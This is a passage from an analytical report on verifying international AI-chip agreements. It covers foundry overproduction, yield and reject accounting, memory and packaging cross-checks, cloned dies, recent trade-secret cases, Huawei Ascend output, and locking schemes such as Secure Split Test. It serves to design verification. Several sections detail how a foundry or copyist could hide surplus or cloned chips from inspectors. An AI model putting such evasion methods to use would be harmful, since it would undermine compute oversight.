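Overproduction belongs in the first row. Of the checks listed there, the one on shipments is probably the weakest. It is modelled on a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed inspectors to weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving a former missile plant. A missile needs a large vehicle, but an H100 die weighs about 1.5 grams at full wafer thickness, so ten thousand of them would weigh 15 kilograms and could leave in the boot of a car.

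Baker also describes two kinds of data centre inspection. In one, inspectors choose identity numbers from the records and ask to see those chips, which reveals any that have gone missing. In the other, they count the chips in a room and read the numbers on some of them, which can reveal unrecorded chips.

A sample drawn from a list can't include a chip that isn't on it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using paperwork to trace a random sample from the manufacturer to the final facility, because tracing every chip would not be feasible. Both methods suit smuggled chips, but to find overproduced ones, inspectors would have to sample physical objects, such as the chips in a server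 room or the rejected dies in a factory's store.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six include production tracking, and only three include inspections of chip factories. The MIRI draft isn't counted among the three, although its Article VI provides for monitoring at factories. Even so, the comparison suggests that researchers have paid more attention to where chips go than to how to confirm how many are made.

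*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that covertly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for the most advanced AI chips infeasible today because of its size and complexity. If these assessments are right, a state that wanted secret chips could more realistically make extra chips at a declared factory than build a secret one.

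The nuclear record is encouraging here. Baker found no sign that any state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared site under full international safeguards. The same system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, which inspectors mostly learned about from intelligence agencies. But nuclear inspectors check material that already exists and can be measured, whereas a foundry inspector has to establish how many working dies came out of each wafer, which the foundry itself learns only from its tests.

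Harack, Trager and colleagues are more cautious in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluding that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort. They list the burden of proving a negative among the challenges, and verifying that a foundry made no other chips would carry that burden. They also point out that states can use some methods, such as satellites, without the other side's cooperation. Counting dies would need that cooperation because it requires access to the factory.

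### An account of 10,000 wafers

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a foundry processes 10,000 wafers of H100 dies. Each die has an area *A* of 814 mm², and each wafer has a radius *r* of 150 mm, so the approximation used earlier for Huawei's dies gives:

dies per wafer ≈ π*r*² / *A* − 2π*r* / √(2*A*) ≈ 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63

The order therefore contains 630,000 candidate dies. Suppose that 70 percent of them work, but the foundry reports 65 percent.

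| | True figure | Foundry's report |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Candidate dies | 630,000 | 630,000 |
| Yield | 70% | 65% |
| Good dies | 441,000 | 409,500 |
| Rejected dies | 189,000 | 220,500 |

The designer receives 409,500 good dies and an invoice for 10,000 wafers, and both match the report. The foundry keeps 31,500 good dies that nobody else has recorded. The foundry can have these packaged and then use or sell them, unless each chip needs an activation key from the designer.

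An overseer could try to expose this by estimating the yield independently. In the simplest textbook model, defects fall at random and a single defect ruins a die. The yield then depends only on the die's area and on *D*, the average number of defects per unit of area:

yield = *e*^(−*AD*)

For a die of 8.14 cm², a yield of 70 percent corresponds to about 0.044 defects per cm², and a yield of 68 percent to about 0.047. An overseer who overestimated the defect rate by 8 percent would put the yield two percentage points too low. Real defects tend to cluster, and chips can survive some of them, so the estimate would be harder in practice.

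Chance variation would be a minor problem. If each die passed or failed independently, the number of good dies would typically be within a few hundred of 441,000. An error in the overseer's estimate is a bigger problem, because it applies to every wafer in the same direction and does not average out. An error of two percentage points amounts to 12,600 dies on this order.

The overseer could detect a surplus of 31,500 despite that uncertainty, but not a surplus of 10,000. The foundry could blame the smaller surplus on an error in the overseer's estimate, and the overseer could not prove otherwise.

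An error of this size would be too large for the MIRI draft. The draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform that many. At the same efficiency, 12,600 H100s would need about 22 hours. A cheat could also make the chips hard to find by putting 6,300 in each of two buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across several sites with little loss of efficiency.

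The foundry could also report its yield honestly but run extra wafers without declaring them. At about 44 good dies per wafer, it would need around 715 extra wafers to make the same 31,500 dies. Even a perfect yield estimate would not expose them. An inspector might find them by comparing the number of wafers declared with the number that passed through the lithography machines, which is why Baker proposes fitting the machines with instruments.

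Purchases of blank wafers are a weaker check. A large plant can start more than 100,000 wafers a month for many customers, and it uses some of them to test its equipment. It could report the missing 715 wafers as broken or as used for another product, so the overseer would need an account of every wafer in the plant, including those for phone chips.

### Rejected and partly working dies

The overseer can avoid estimating the yield by accounting for the rejects. Every candidate die has to end up somewhere:

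candidate dies = dies sold + dies stored + dies destroyed

In the example, the foundry says it sold 409,500 dies and rejected 220,500. If it claims to have destroyed all the rejects, inspectors who watched the destruction should have counted 220,500 dies. But only 189,000 actually failed, so the foundry would be 31,500 short. It could make up the difference by destroying good dies, but then it would have no surplus left. An official could not do this accounting from the US foundry reports, which omit the figures needed.

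Out-of-specification counterfeits are made from rejected dies. Article V of the MIRI draft, which covers chips that countries already hold, treats broken, defective and surplus AI chips as functional until the coalition's technical body certifies their destruction. Nobody may destroy them without oversight or salvage parts from them without permission. The article doesn't expressly mention dies that fail at the factory, but the accounts would have a large gap if the annexes to Article VI left them out.

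The rule covers dies that failed a test because many of them still work in part. The main server version of the H100 uses 132 of the die's 144 processing units, so a die with a few faulty units can still pass. Nvidia has also sold a version that uses only 114 units, about 86 percent as many, so a die too faulty for the first version may be good enough for the second.

A foundry could exploit this without misreporting its yield. Suppose 65 percent of the dies meet the designer's standard and another 5 percent have between 114 and 131 working units. If the designer has not asked for the lower grade, the foundry can truthfully report a yield of 65 percent and still keep 31,500 usable dies, which an overseer who counted only good dies would miss. These would be out-of-specification chips, because the designer knows they exist and believes they are scrap.

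Inspectors therefore need at least three categories for tested dies: those that meet the full standard, those that work in part and those that don't work at all. They also need to know which dies in each category the factory has sold, stored or destroyed. Weighing the scrap isn't enough, because a factory could add other silicon to make up the weight.

Inspectors could get a better count from the dies that a packager rejects. After sawing a wafer, a packager usually holds the dies on an adhesive film, picks off the good ones and leaves the rejects. If an H100 wafer had 63 candidate dies and 19 rejects are still on the film, 44 dies have been removed. If the foundry reported only 41 good dies, that is three too many. The inspector would have to see the film before anyone threw it away and identify which wafer it came from, so that the packager couldn't show the same film twice.

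The foundry might instead leave the good dies among the rejects and collect them later. Inspectors could find them by retesting a random sample. In the example, 31,500 of the 220,500 reported rejects work, or one in seven. An inspector who retested 30 would have about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one working die. If the foundry had hidden only 630 good dies, the inspector would have to retest about 1,400 for the same chance. Baker and colleagues warn that small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise when verification relies on sampling and approximation.

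Finding one working die among the rejects would not prove fraud, because a die can fail for running too slowly or using too much power and still work in a retest. Inspectors would have to agree in advance on how many such dies to accept. They would also need the designer's test program and a test machine that the foundry could not manipulate.

### Memory, packaging and other inputs

Even if a foundry deceives the inspectors about its dies, it still has to turn them into working chips. Each H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 31,500 H100s need 157,500 stacks. An overseer could compare the number of stacks that memory makers shipped with the total number in finished packages, in storage, and recorded as broken.

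The declared order of 409,500 chips would use about 2.05 million stacks, and the secret chips would bring the total to about 2.2 million. To hide the difference, a packager would have to claim that about 7 percent of its stacks had arrived faulty or broken during assembly. That might be believable, since packaging destroys some parts, as Huawei's losses show. Broken stacks therefore need to be counted before they are destroyed, just as rejected dies do.

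An overseer who looked only at world totals would be unlikely to notice 157,500 extra stacks. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 million and 2 million H100s in 2024. Those chips would need the same number of packages and between 7.5 million and 10 million stacks, so the secret order would add only about 2 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Those chips would contain about 100 million stacks at five per chip, though the number per chip varies between models. The overseer therefore has to make the comparison for each product and each packager.

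Bare dies in storage need no memory, as Huawei's stock of TSMC dies showed, so a foundry could also keep its surplus for two years without the memory accounts showing anything unusual. A running total of all dies and stacks ever made, minus those verifiably used or destroyed, would therefore be more useful than accounts that cover a single quarter or year.

Other inputs and stages can be checked in the same way:

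| Input or stage | Needed for 31,500 H100s | How a cheat might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 157,500 stacks | Use old stock, or claim that stacks broke |
| The silicon slice that connects the die to its memory | 31,500 slices | Overstate losses in manufacturing |
| Packaging | 31,500 packages | Use a packager the overseer doesn't watch |
| Final test | 31,500 tests | Test the chips elsewhere, or skip some tests |
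| Server assembly | About 3,900 servers with eight GPUs each | Use an assembler the overseer doesn't watch |

The memory check is probably the best of these because the memory usually comes from an independent company. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes Nvidia's supply chain, in which SK hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the memory and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron build the final systems. None of these companies has an obvious reason to help TSMC hide dies, although any of them might sell parts without asking who the buyer really is.

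The packaging check is less independent. TSMC's CoWoS method dominates the advanced packaging used for the leading AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at a comparable scale or yield. Inspectors therefore know where to look, but the same company may count both the dies and the finished packages, so agreement between the two counts would prove little if TSMC were the suspect.

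When a foundry does use outside packagers, inspecting one isn't enough. Suppose the foundry in the example sends the 409,500 declared dies to one packager and the other 31,500 to a second. The first packager's books would balance, because it received the declared number of dies and bought five stacks for each. Only someone with both packagers' books could add up the dies and find 441,000. If the second packager were in a country outside the agreement, the overseer might never see its books and would have to rely on the memory makers' sales records.

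### Costs, trade secrets and collusion

The number of inspections seems manageable. Baker estimates that, as a share of the world economy, checking the AI chips in data centres would cost less than ten times as much as nuclear inspections, and perhaps less than nuclear inspections themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Visiting each of two dozen advanced chip plants every week would add fewer than 1,300 a year.

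But counting every die would probably require inspectors to be on site all the time. Scher and colleagues give American precedents for this in their discussion of data centres. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present.

Disruption to the plants would probably be the greater burden. Instruments on the machines could interfere with production, and a plant that failed to satisfy the inspectors would have to stop making AI chips. The disruption would also extend well beyond AI chips, because the overseer needs an account of every wafer in a plant. TSMC earned 74 percent of its wafer revenue in 2025 from processes at 7 nanometres and below, which also make phone chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge production tracking sufficient on technical grounds,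 but they deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

Foundries would also object to revealing their yields. A competitor that knew a foundry's yield could work out much of its cost per chip, and customers could use the figure to demand lower prices. The wafer counts would show how much each customer had ordered, perhaps months before a product went on sale. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

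Baker and colleagues describe a technique that could reduce this risk. Both sides would secure a small computer cluster that accepts confidential information but releases only a limited result, such as whether an AI developer has complied with a rule. They propose it mainly for checking how data centres use their chips, but it could also work for factory accounts. The foundry, the packagers and the memory makers would each enter their figures, and the cluster would report only whether the totals matched. It could not verify the figures, so someone would still have to count dies and watch the machines.

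If a foundry, a packager and a memory maker all lied consistently, their accounts would match, but more employees would know about the lie with each company that took part. Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblower programmes and interviews could expose collusion, though they think it is unclear how reliable either would be, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. One of their interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, since it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

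That safeguard would be weaker against overproduction, which needs no change to the masks. The technicians running the wafers would see an ordinary order, so a foundry that understated its yield might need help only from a few people with access to the test data and whoever moved the dies.

Collusion is a greater danger when one state controls the whole supply chain. To make Nvidia chips secretly, TSMC in Taiwan would need memory from a South Korean or American company, and those countries' governments might not want to help. In China, SMIC could make the logic dies, CXMT the memory and other domestic firms the packages. The government could order all of them to keep matching false accounts and could punish employees who spoke to inspectors. China's output is much smaller than TSMC's, but comparing the companies' books would be least useful there, so inspectors would have to rely on what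 they could count themselves.

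## Cloned dies, from ordinary chips to AI accelerators

A perfect count of the dies at Nvidia's foundry would miss a copy of an Nvidia chip made at another factory. Counterfeiters already copy cheap chips, though in one of the best-documented cases they imitated the chip's function with a different circuit. An AI accelerator, a processor built for AI work, would be far harder to copy. Huawei designs its own Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's, so an overseer could miss them even if nobody had cloned a chip.

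### Two ways to copy a die

Guin and colleagues describe two ways to clone a chip, by reverse engineering it or by using illegally obtained design data. The main motive for both is to avoid the large cost of developing a chip.

A copyist who uses reverse engineering dissolves the package of a finished chip, strips the die one layer at a time and photographs each layer. From the photographs they work out how the transistors connect, then draw a new layout for the factory that will make the copy.

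Stolen design files save the copyist all of that work, but they suit only one manufacturing process. Each foundry has its own rules for how narrow a wire can be and how close it can run to the next one, so another foundry may be unable to print a layout that follows TSMC's rules.

| | Overproduced chip | Clone from stolen files | Clone by reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | One the designer hired | Usually one the designer doesn't know about | Usually one the designer doesn't know about |
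| Masks | The ones the designer paid for | New masks from the designer's layout | New masks from a redrawn layout |
| Identity data | The factory may be able to write valid numbers | The copyist invents numbers or copies them from genuine chips | The same, or the copyist leaves out the identity circuit |
| Physical evidence | None, if the factory follows its normal procedure | Slight traces of a different factory's machines and materials | A different layout and often a different die size |

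A thief could also take the files to the original foundry and order the chips under another company's name. The manufacturing process would be the same, so the dies could be physically identical to genuine ones. But the foundry would already have the original layout and could compare it with the new one. It would also have counted the dies, as TSMC did with Sophgo's order.

### The imitation FTDI chip

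The British company FTDI sells the FT232RL, a chip that connects a computer's USB port to devices with an older serial interface. According to Hackaday's *Adafruit Interviews The CEO Of FTDI* (2016), the company first learned of copies of the chip through a Chinese-made cable that behaved strangely. FTDI could not reproduce the behaviour, so it obtained some of the cables and examined the chip inside. The chip's architecture differed significantly from that of a genuine FT232RL.

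Zeptobars, a site that publishes photographs of the insides of chips, compares a genuine die with an imitation in *FTDI FT232RL* (2014). The areas in the table are calculated from its measurements.

| | Genuine | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Package marking | Laser-engraved | Printed |
| Die size | 3,288 × 3,209 µm | 3,489 × 3,480 µm |
| Die area | 10.6 mm² | 12.1 mm² |
| Manufacturing process | 600–800 nm | 500 nm |
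| Area of one memory cell | 123 µm² | 68 µm² in one block, 132 µm² in another |

The imitation had the word "SUPEREAL" on its die and far more contact pads than it needed. Zeptobars concluded that the copyists had used a microcontroller, a small general-purpose computer on a chip, whose program depends on a single mask. They could make it behave like FTDI's chip by replacing only that mask, which is much cheaper than making a full set of masks. The spare pads would be left over from the microcontroller's other uses.

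Zeptobars also considered why the copyists sold the chip under FTDI's name instead of their own. This way, they avoided paying for a USB vendor number, getting drivers signed by Microsoft, and advertising. Manufacturers could put the imitation straight into existing products, whereas sales of a new chip would have taken two or three years to grow. The copyists saved little on the silicon itself, because the genuine and cloned dies each cost about 10 to 15 cents to make.

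The imitation worked fairly well until FTDI released a driver (the software a computer uses to operate the chip) that could recognise imitations over USB. With this driver, an imitation sent only zeros. The copyists had matched the behaviour that older drivers relied on, but they could not have anticipated every later check without recovering FTDI's full circuit. Users could avoid the problem by keeping driver version 2.08.14 or earlier.

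In October 2014 a further driver update disabled imitations by resetting the product number that identifies them to a computer. Many of the people affected had no way of knowing which chip was inside the products they had bought. By 25 October the driver was no longer available through Windows Update.

The copyists reproduced the chip's behaviour but not its layout, so this imitation was not strictly a cloned die. It was counterfeit because its package carried a false name.

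A fake of the nRF24L01+, a radio chip from the Norwegian company Nordic, is harder to classify. Zeptobars' *Nordic NRF24L01+* (2015) gives the genuine die as 1,876 × 1,761 µm, made with a 250 nm process, and the fake as 2,014 × 1,966 µm, made with a 350 nm process. The fake's area is about 20 percent larger. Enlarging the original layout to suit the older process would have nearly doubled the area, so the copyists probably redrew much of the circuit.

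The packages had similar markings, and nobody had yet reported a difference in how the two chips worked. Zeptobars expected the fake to use slightly more power and be slightly less sensitive. An ordinary buyer would hardly notice either difference, so in this case the best evidence came from opening the chip.

### What copying an AI accelerator would take

The FTDI copyists could use a cheap microcontroller because the original chip did a simple job. Nobody can imitate an AI accelerator that way, because people buy it for its speed, which a microcontroller can't match. The copyist would need to reproduce most of the circuit, which can contain tens of billions of transistors.

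Reverse engineering an AI chip would be very slow. An optical microscope can show the 600 nm features of an old USB chip, but the finest wires in an AI chip are far too small for one. The copyist would need electron-microscope images of every layer and software to turn them into a circuit. Stealing the complete design files would avoid this work, so theft is the more plausible route.

The copyist would still need a suitable factory. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin GPU fits roughly 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. The most advanced process that China's SMIC uses in mass production fits 113 million. A single logic die can't be much larger than about 850 mm². A design that filled this area at TSMC would need about 1,700 mm² at SMIC, so the copyist would have to split it into at least two dies and design new connections between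 them. This would bring back much of the design work that copying is meant to avoid.

An older Nvidia chip would be easier to clone, because TSMC made it with a less dense process, and it could still be worth copying. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

However, large dies are expensive to make on a less mature process because more of them contain a defect. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei moved from two logic dies of about 665 mm² in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the 950. The simple yield model used earlier for the H100 shows the effect. Suppose the factory has 0.2 defects per cm², a figure chosen only for illustration:

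| Die | Area | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 45% |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 26% |
| Copied H100 | 814 mm² | 20% |

Each clone would also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Epoch AI considers this memory the main limit on Huawei's production, so a supply of cloned dies might not let China make many more AI chips. Cloning Nvidia's dies could still let China get more computing power from the memory it has, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips currently provide nearly three times as much per gigabyte as Huawei's. However, SMIC could not make Nvidia's latest designs without major changes.

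The best reason to clone an Nvidia chip may be to run its software. Developers program Nvidia's GPUs with CUDA, which Epoch AI considers far more mature than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. A faithful clone might run CUDA programs without changes, but its owner would depend on software from Nvidia, which wants to detect clones. Like the FTDI imitations, the clones might stop working after an update. The owner could keep an old version and do without later improvements, which might be tolerable for a large data centre with its own engineers.

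### What the thieves took in recent cases

Design files describe one chip, while process secrets concern how a foundry makes any chip, such as how it etches each layer. Making a cloned chip takes both a design and a factory able to print it, so the two kinds of theft could complement each other. Three recent cases involved information about AI systems or manufacturing processes, and there are probably others.

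The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, comes closest to the theft of an AI chip design. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the stolen information covered several parts of Google's AI supercomputers:

- the TPU, Google's own AI chip, and the systems built around it
- systems that use GPUs
- the SmartNIC, a custom networking component
- software that lets chips communicate and combines thousands of them into a supercomputer

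The 2025 indictment accused Ding of uploading more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, as the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

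The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. He said the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

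NDTV Profit's description mentions TPU chips but not the layout files a foundry would need. Ding's plans also seem to have been about systems. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from his Chinese company, Zhisuan, which proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's "ten-thousand-card computational power platform". Such information could help a company connect thousands of chips it already has, but it would not be enough to make a TPU.

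The second case involved TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), prosecutors said he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information so that his new employer could improve its equipment and win more orders from TSMC. The secrets included information about etching equipment for 2-nanometre production.

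The engineers opened files on their work laptops, and Chen photographed the screens with his phone, according to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. Another TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, had no access to the database, so he used an unwitting colleague's account.

In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, and two other engineers to three and two years. It also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese arm NT$150 million (about US$4.7 million). The company could have the fine suspended by paying the same total to TSMC and the treasury. The Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July, making their sentences final (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026)).

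The third case is more directly connected to China but is still an allegation. On 20 July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, with copying 21 technical documents. AsiaOne's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employee over alleged theft of trade secrets* says he planned to use them in China, where he and a partner from Hong Kong were setting up a company to analyse semiconductor materials.

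According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan charges ex-TSMC employee over attempted tech leak to China*, Chen allegedly copied the documents to prove his expertise to financial backers and technical experts. The two men also allegedly meant to recruit people inside Taiwan's chip industry to pass on technology. Prosecutors, who are seeking a seven-year sentence, said TSMC noticed the copying and recovered all the documents.

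None of these cases is known to have produced a cloned AI accelerator. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a copyist with a willing factory and a private buyer would have no reason to show the chip to anyone else. The victim's computer logs might expose a theft, as they did with the unauthorized copying at TSMC, without revealing what a distant factory later made.

### A clone without the original's keys

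Every chip of a given model has the same layout, so the layout can't include a secret key that the factory writes into each finished chip. Someone who steals the layout can add other keys, but they won't match the designer's records. Reproducing a physically unclonable function doesn't help either, because each copy will have a different signature.

Copying a stored number is easier. Guin and colleagues warn that reverse-engineering tools can read even an encrypted number from a chip. A counterfeiter could then write a genuine chip's number into a clone, and an inspector who checked only the number would find a valid entry.

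A registry might detect an attempt to register the same number twice. *ICtoken* (Balla, Zhao and Koushanfar, 2024) proposes a shared digital ledger that rejects a chip if its identifier is already enrolled and requires the signature of an enrolled owner. But none of the listed enrolment steps checks who owns the design, so on those steps alone, an enrolled owner could register clones under new numbers. A buyer of secret chips would more likely not register them at all.

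Clones should therefore be relatively easy to expose by testing their keys or opening them, but an inspector has to find them first.

The clone may also lack features that an overseer relies on. Suppose an agreement requires AI chips to include a circuit for verifying their location. A foundry that overproduces the chips with the designer's masks will print that circuit too, although somebody may later disable it. A copyist needs new masks, so they can leave the circuit out. If they work from stolen design files, though, they would have to find the circuit and any lock in the design, then remove them without breaking the rest of the chip.

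Compatible chips with different security functions are already on sale. MIFARE Classic is a contactless card chip developed and licensed by the Dutch company NXP. Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, the leading Chinese maker of unlicensed compatible versions, released one in 2020 with extra protection against attacks that use only the card. Teuwen's paper *MIFARE Classic* describes several ways to defeat this protection. Quarkslab, the security company where he works, says the work also uncovered a hardware backdoor.

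A compatible chip can therefore do the original's job and still have functions the original's designer never included. Even if a cloned AI accelerator gave the same results as the original in ordinary use, its location check might not work, or someone might have added a way around it.

### Ascend chips as a source outside the seven types

An Ascend chip can be unregistered without being counterfeit. If Huawei designs the chip, SMIC makes only the number Huawei ordered, and a customer buys it as an Ascend, nobody has copied a die, exceeded a contract or lied to the buyer. SMIC has recorded the chip and Huawei knows about it, but if an international agreement covered the chip and China did not declare it, the agreement's overseer would have no entry for it.

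Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and, in its median estimate, will produce 1.5 million in 2026. On paper, the 2026 chips would have as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output for the year, which would equal about 23 million H100s.

Not all of these chips are fully Chinese-made, because some use what remains of Huawei's stock of foreign dies and memory. Epoch AI divides the 2026 estimate by chip and memory supply:

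| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, possibly from China's CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | High-bandwidth memory from Huawei's foreign stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from the Chinese firms CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

If CXMT does supply the 950PR's memory, about 990,000 of the chips would have both logic and memory from Chinese factories. At half an H100 each, they would equal about 500,000 H100s in computing power, and neither their dies nor their memory would appear in foreign suppliers' sales records.

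The 950PR also weakens checks based on high-bandwidth memory, which work well for Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower than high-bandwidth memory and easier for Chinese factories to make in quantity. The chip is designed for the stage when a model processes the user's input, which depends less on fast memory. An overseer who estimated Huawei's output from its high-bandwidth memory alone would miss half of the chips in the table, and an agreement that defined AI chips by that memory would not cover them.

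Epoch AI based its 2026 total on estimates of how much memory Huawei could obtain, and it describes the exact mix as uncertain. Its median is close to a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units, but neither figure is an independent count. If 1 percent of those chips went undeclared, the overseer would be missing 15,000 chips with the computing power of about 8,800 H100s. Estimates like these are far too rough to reveal a gap that small.

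## Chips that stay locked until someone outside the factory activates them

Counting every die requires inspectors inside the factory. Another approach is to design chips that don't work until someone outside the factory unlocks them. This is one form of hardware metering, a set of methods for counting, identifying or activating each chip a factory makes, all under the designer's control. *Hardware Metering* (Tehranipoor, 2018), a lecture by one of the engineers behind a scheme called Secure Split Test, divides these methods into passive and active ones. Passive methods give each chip an identity, while active ones also let the designer decide whether it works.

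### Identities that someone has to check

The simplest passive method is a serial number on the package or in fuses on the die. A dishonest factory can defeat it by giving an extra chip the same number as a legitimate one. Tehranipoor points out that nobody is likely to come across both among millions of chips.

A physically unclonable function is harder to copy because the factory doesn't choose the chip's identity. One kind uses SRAM, the fast memory inside most chips. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026), in *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, explain that tiny mismatches between a memory cell's transistors determine whether it settles on 0 or 1 when the power comes on. A cell usually settles the same way each time, so the pattern across many cells serves as a fingerprint.

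Another kind, which Guin and colleagues describe, sends two signals along paths designed to be the same length and records which arrives first. The inspector's input, called a challenge, selects the paths. A trusted party records the chip's responses to a list of challenges in advance. An inspector later sends an unused challenge from the list, so someone who overheard an earlier check can't replay its answer.

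Noise, temperature, voltage and ageing can flip some of the bits in these fingerprints. Suppose a fingerprint has 128 bits and each has a 2 percent chance of flipping. Only about 8 percent of readings would match the stored fingerprint exactly, but a typical reading would differ from it in just two or three bits. The fingerprints of two different chips would differ in about 64, so an inspector can safely accept a near match.

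In the earlier example of an H100 order, with 409,500 declared chips and 31,500 secret ones, the type of identity each chip carries strongly affects an inspector's chance of detecting the secret chips. Suppose the inspector could check 1,000 chips drawn at random from all 441,000. If the secret chips carried copies of valid serial numbers, the inspector would have only about a 15 percent chance of finding two chips with the same number. If every chip had an unclonable fingerprint and the database held only the declared chips' fingerprints, about 71 of the 1,000 would have no entry.

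This calculation assumes that the secret chips are among those the inspector can sample. Tehranipoor stresses that unclonable identities don't prevent overproduction, because the designer has to get hold of an extra chip before checking its identity. A buyer who keeps the chips in an undeclared building never has to show them to anyone.

### EPIC and the problem of testing a locked chip

Under active metering, a chip doesn't work without a key, so nobody has to find the extra chips. One method adds states to the chip's control logic. The chip starts in one of these added states, and only a secret sequence of inputs leads to normal operation. Another method adds gates to the signal paths, and these gates corrupt the chip's results until the right key arrives.

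Roy, Koushanfar and Markov used the second method in EPIC (Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits), a scheme they published in 2008. Tehranipoor describes how it works:

1. Every chip of a given model contains the designer's public key, which anyone may know. The designer keeps the matching private key secret.
2. When a chip first powers up, it generates its own public and private keys and burns them into fuses.
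3. The foundry sends the chip's public key to the designer.
4. The designer uses it, together with its own private key, to encrypt the code that unlocks this model.
5. The foundry enters the result into the chip, which decrypts it and starts to work.

The encrypted code works on only one chip, so the foundry can't reuse it. But Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014), in *CSST*, point out that with schemes of this type a factory normally has to unlock a chip before testing it. The factory can therefore ask for more keys than it needs and blame a low yield. The designer can't check this, because a chip's public key doesn't show whether the chip works.

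### How Secure Split Test works

Secure Split Test (SST) lets the factory test a chip that is still locked. Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor (2013), in *Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly*, introduced two requirements: the designer must verify the test results, and the designer must supply a key before the chip functions correctly. All three also worked on the 2014 follow-up by Rahman and colleagues, which sets out the original procedure:

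1. Each die generates a random number and stores it in memory that can be written only once.
2. The foundry sends this number to the designer, who secretly alters it and encrypts the result. This is the test key for that die.
3. The foundry enters the test key and runs the tests. The die decrypts the key and uses it to scramble its responses.
4. The foundry sends the scrambled responses to the designer, who knows what a good die would have produced and decides whether this one passes.
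5. Dies that pass go to the packager, which repeats the procedure with new test keys.
6. The designer sends a final key for each chip that passes again, and this key unlocks it.

The lock consists of gates scattered through the circuit, each of which either passes a signal unchanged or flips it. For one such gate:

output = signal ⊕ *R* ⊕ *K*

Here *R* is one bit of the die's random number, *K* is the matching bit of the decrypted key, and ⊕ is the "exclusive or" operation, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. When *K* equals *R*, they cancel out and the gate passes the signal unchanged; otherwise, it flips the signal. A random key would make about half of the gates flip their signals, and the chip would produce nonsense. The factory can't produce the right key because that requires the designer's private key.

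The scrambling in step 3 also stops the factory from making a faulty die appear to pass, because the factory doesn't know what a correct response looks like. Guin and colleagues therefore list SST as a defence against out-of-specification chips as well as overproduced and cloned ones. They rate hardware metering and physically unclonable functions as useful only against overproduced and cloned chips.

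### What happens to the 701st chip

Suppose a foundry makes 1,000 dies and 750 of them work, but it wants the designer to believe that only 700 do. For simplicity, assume that packaging destroys none.

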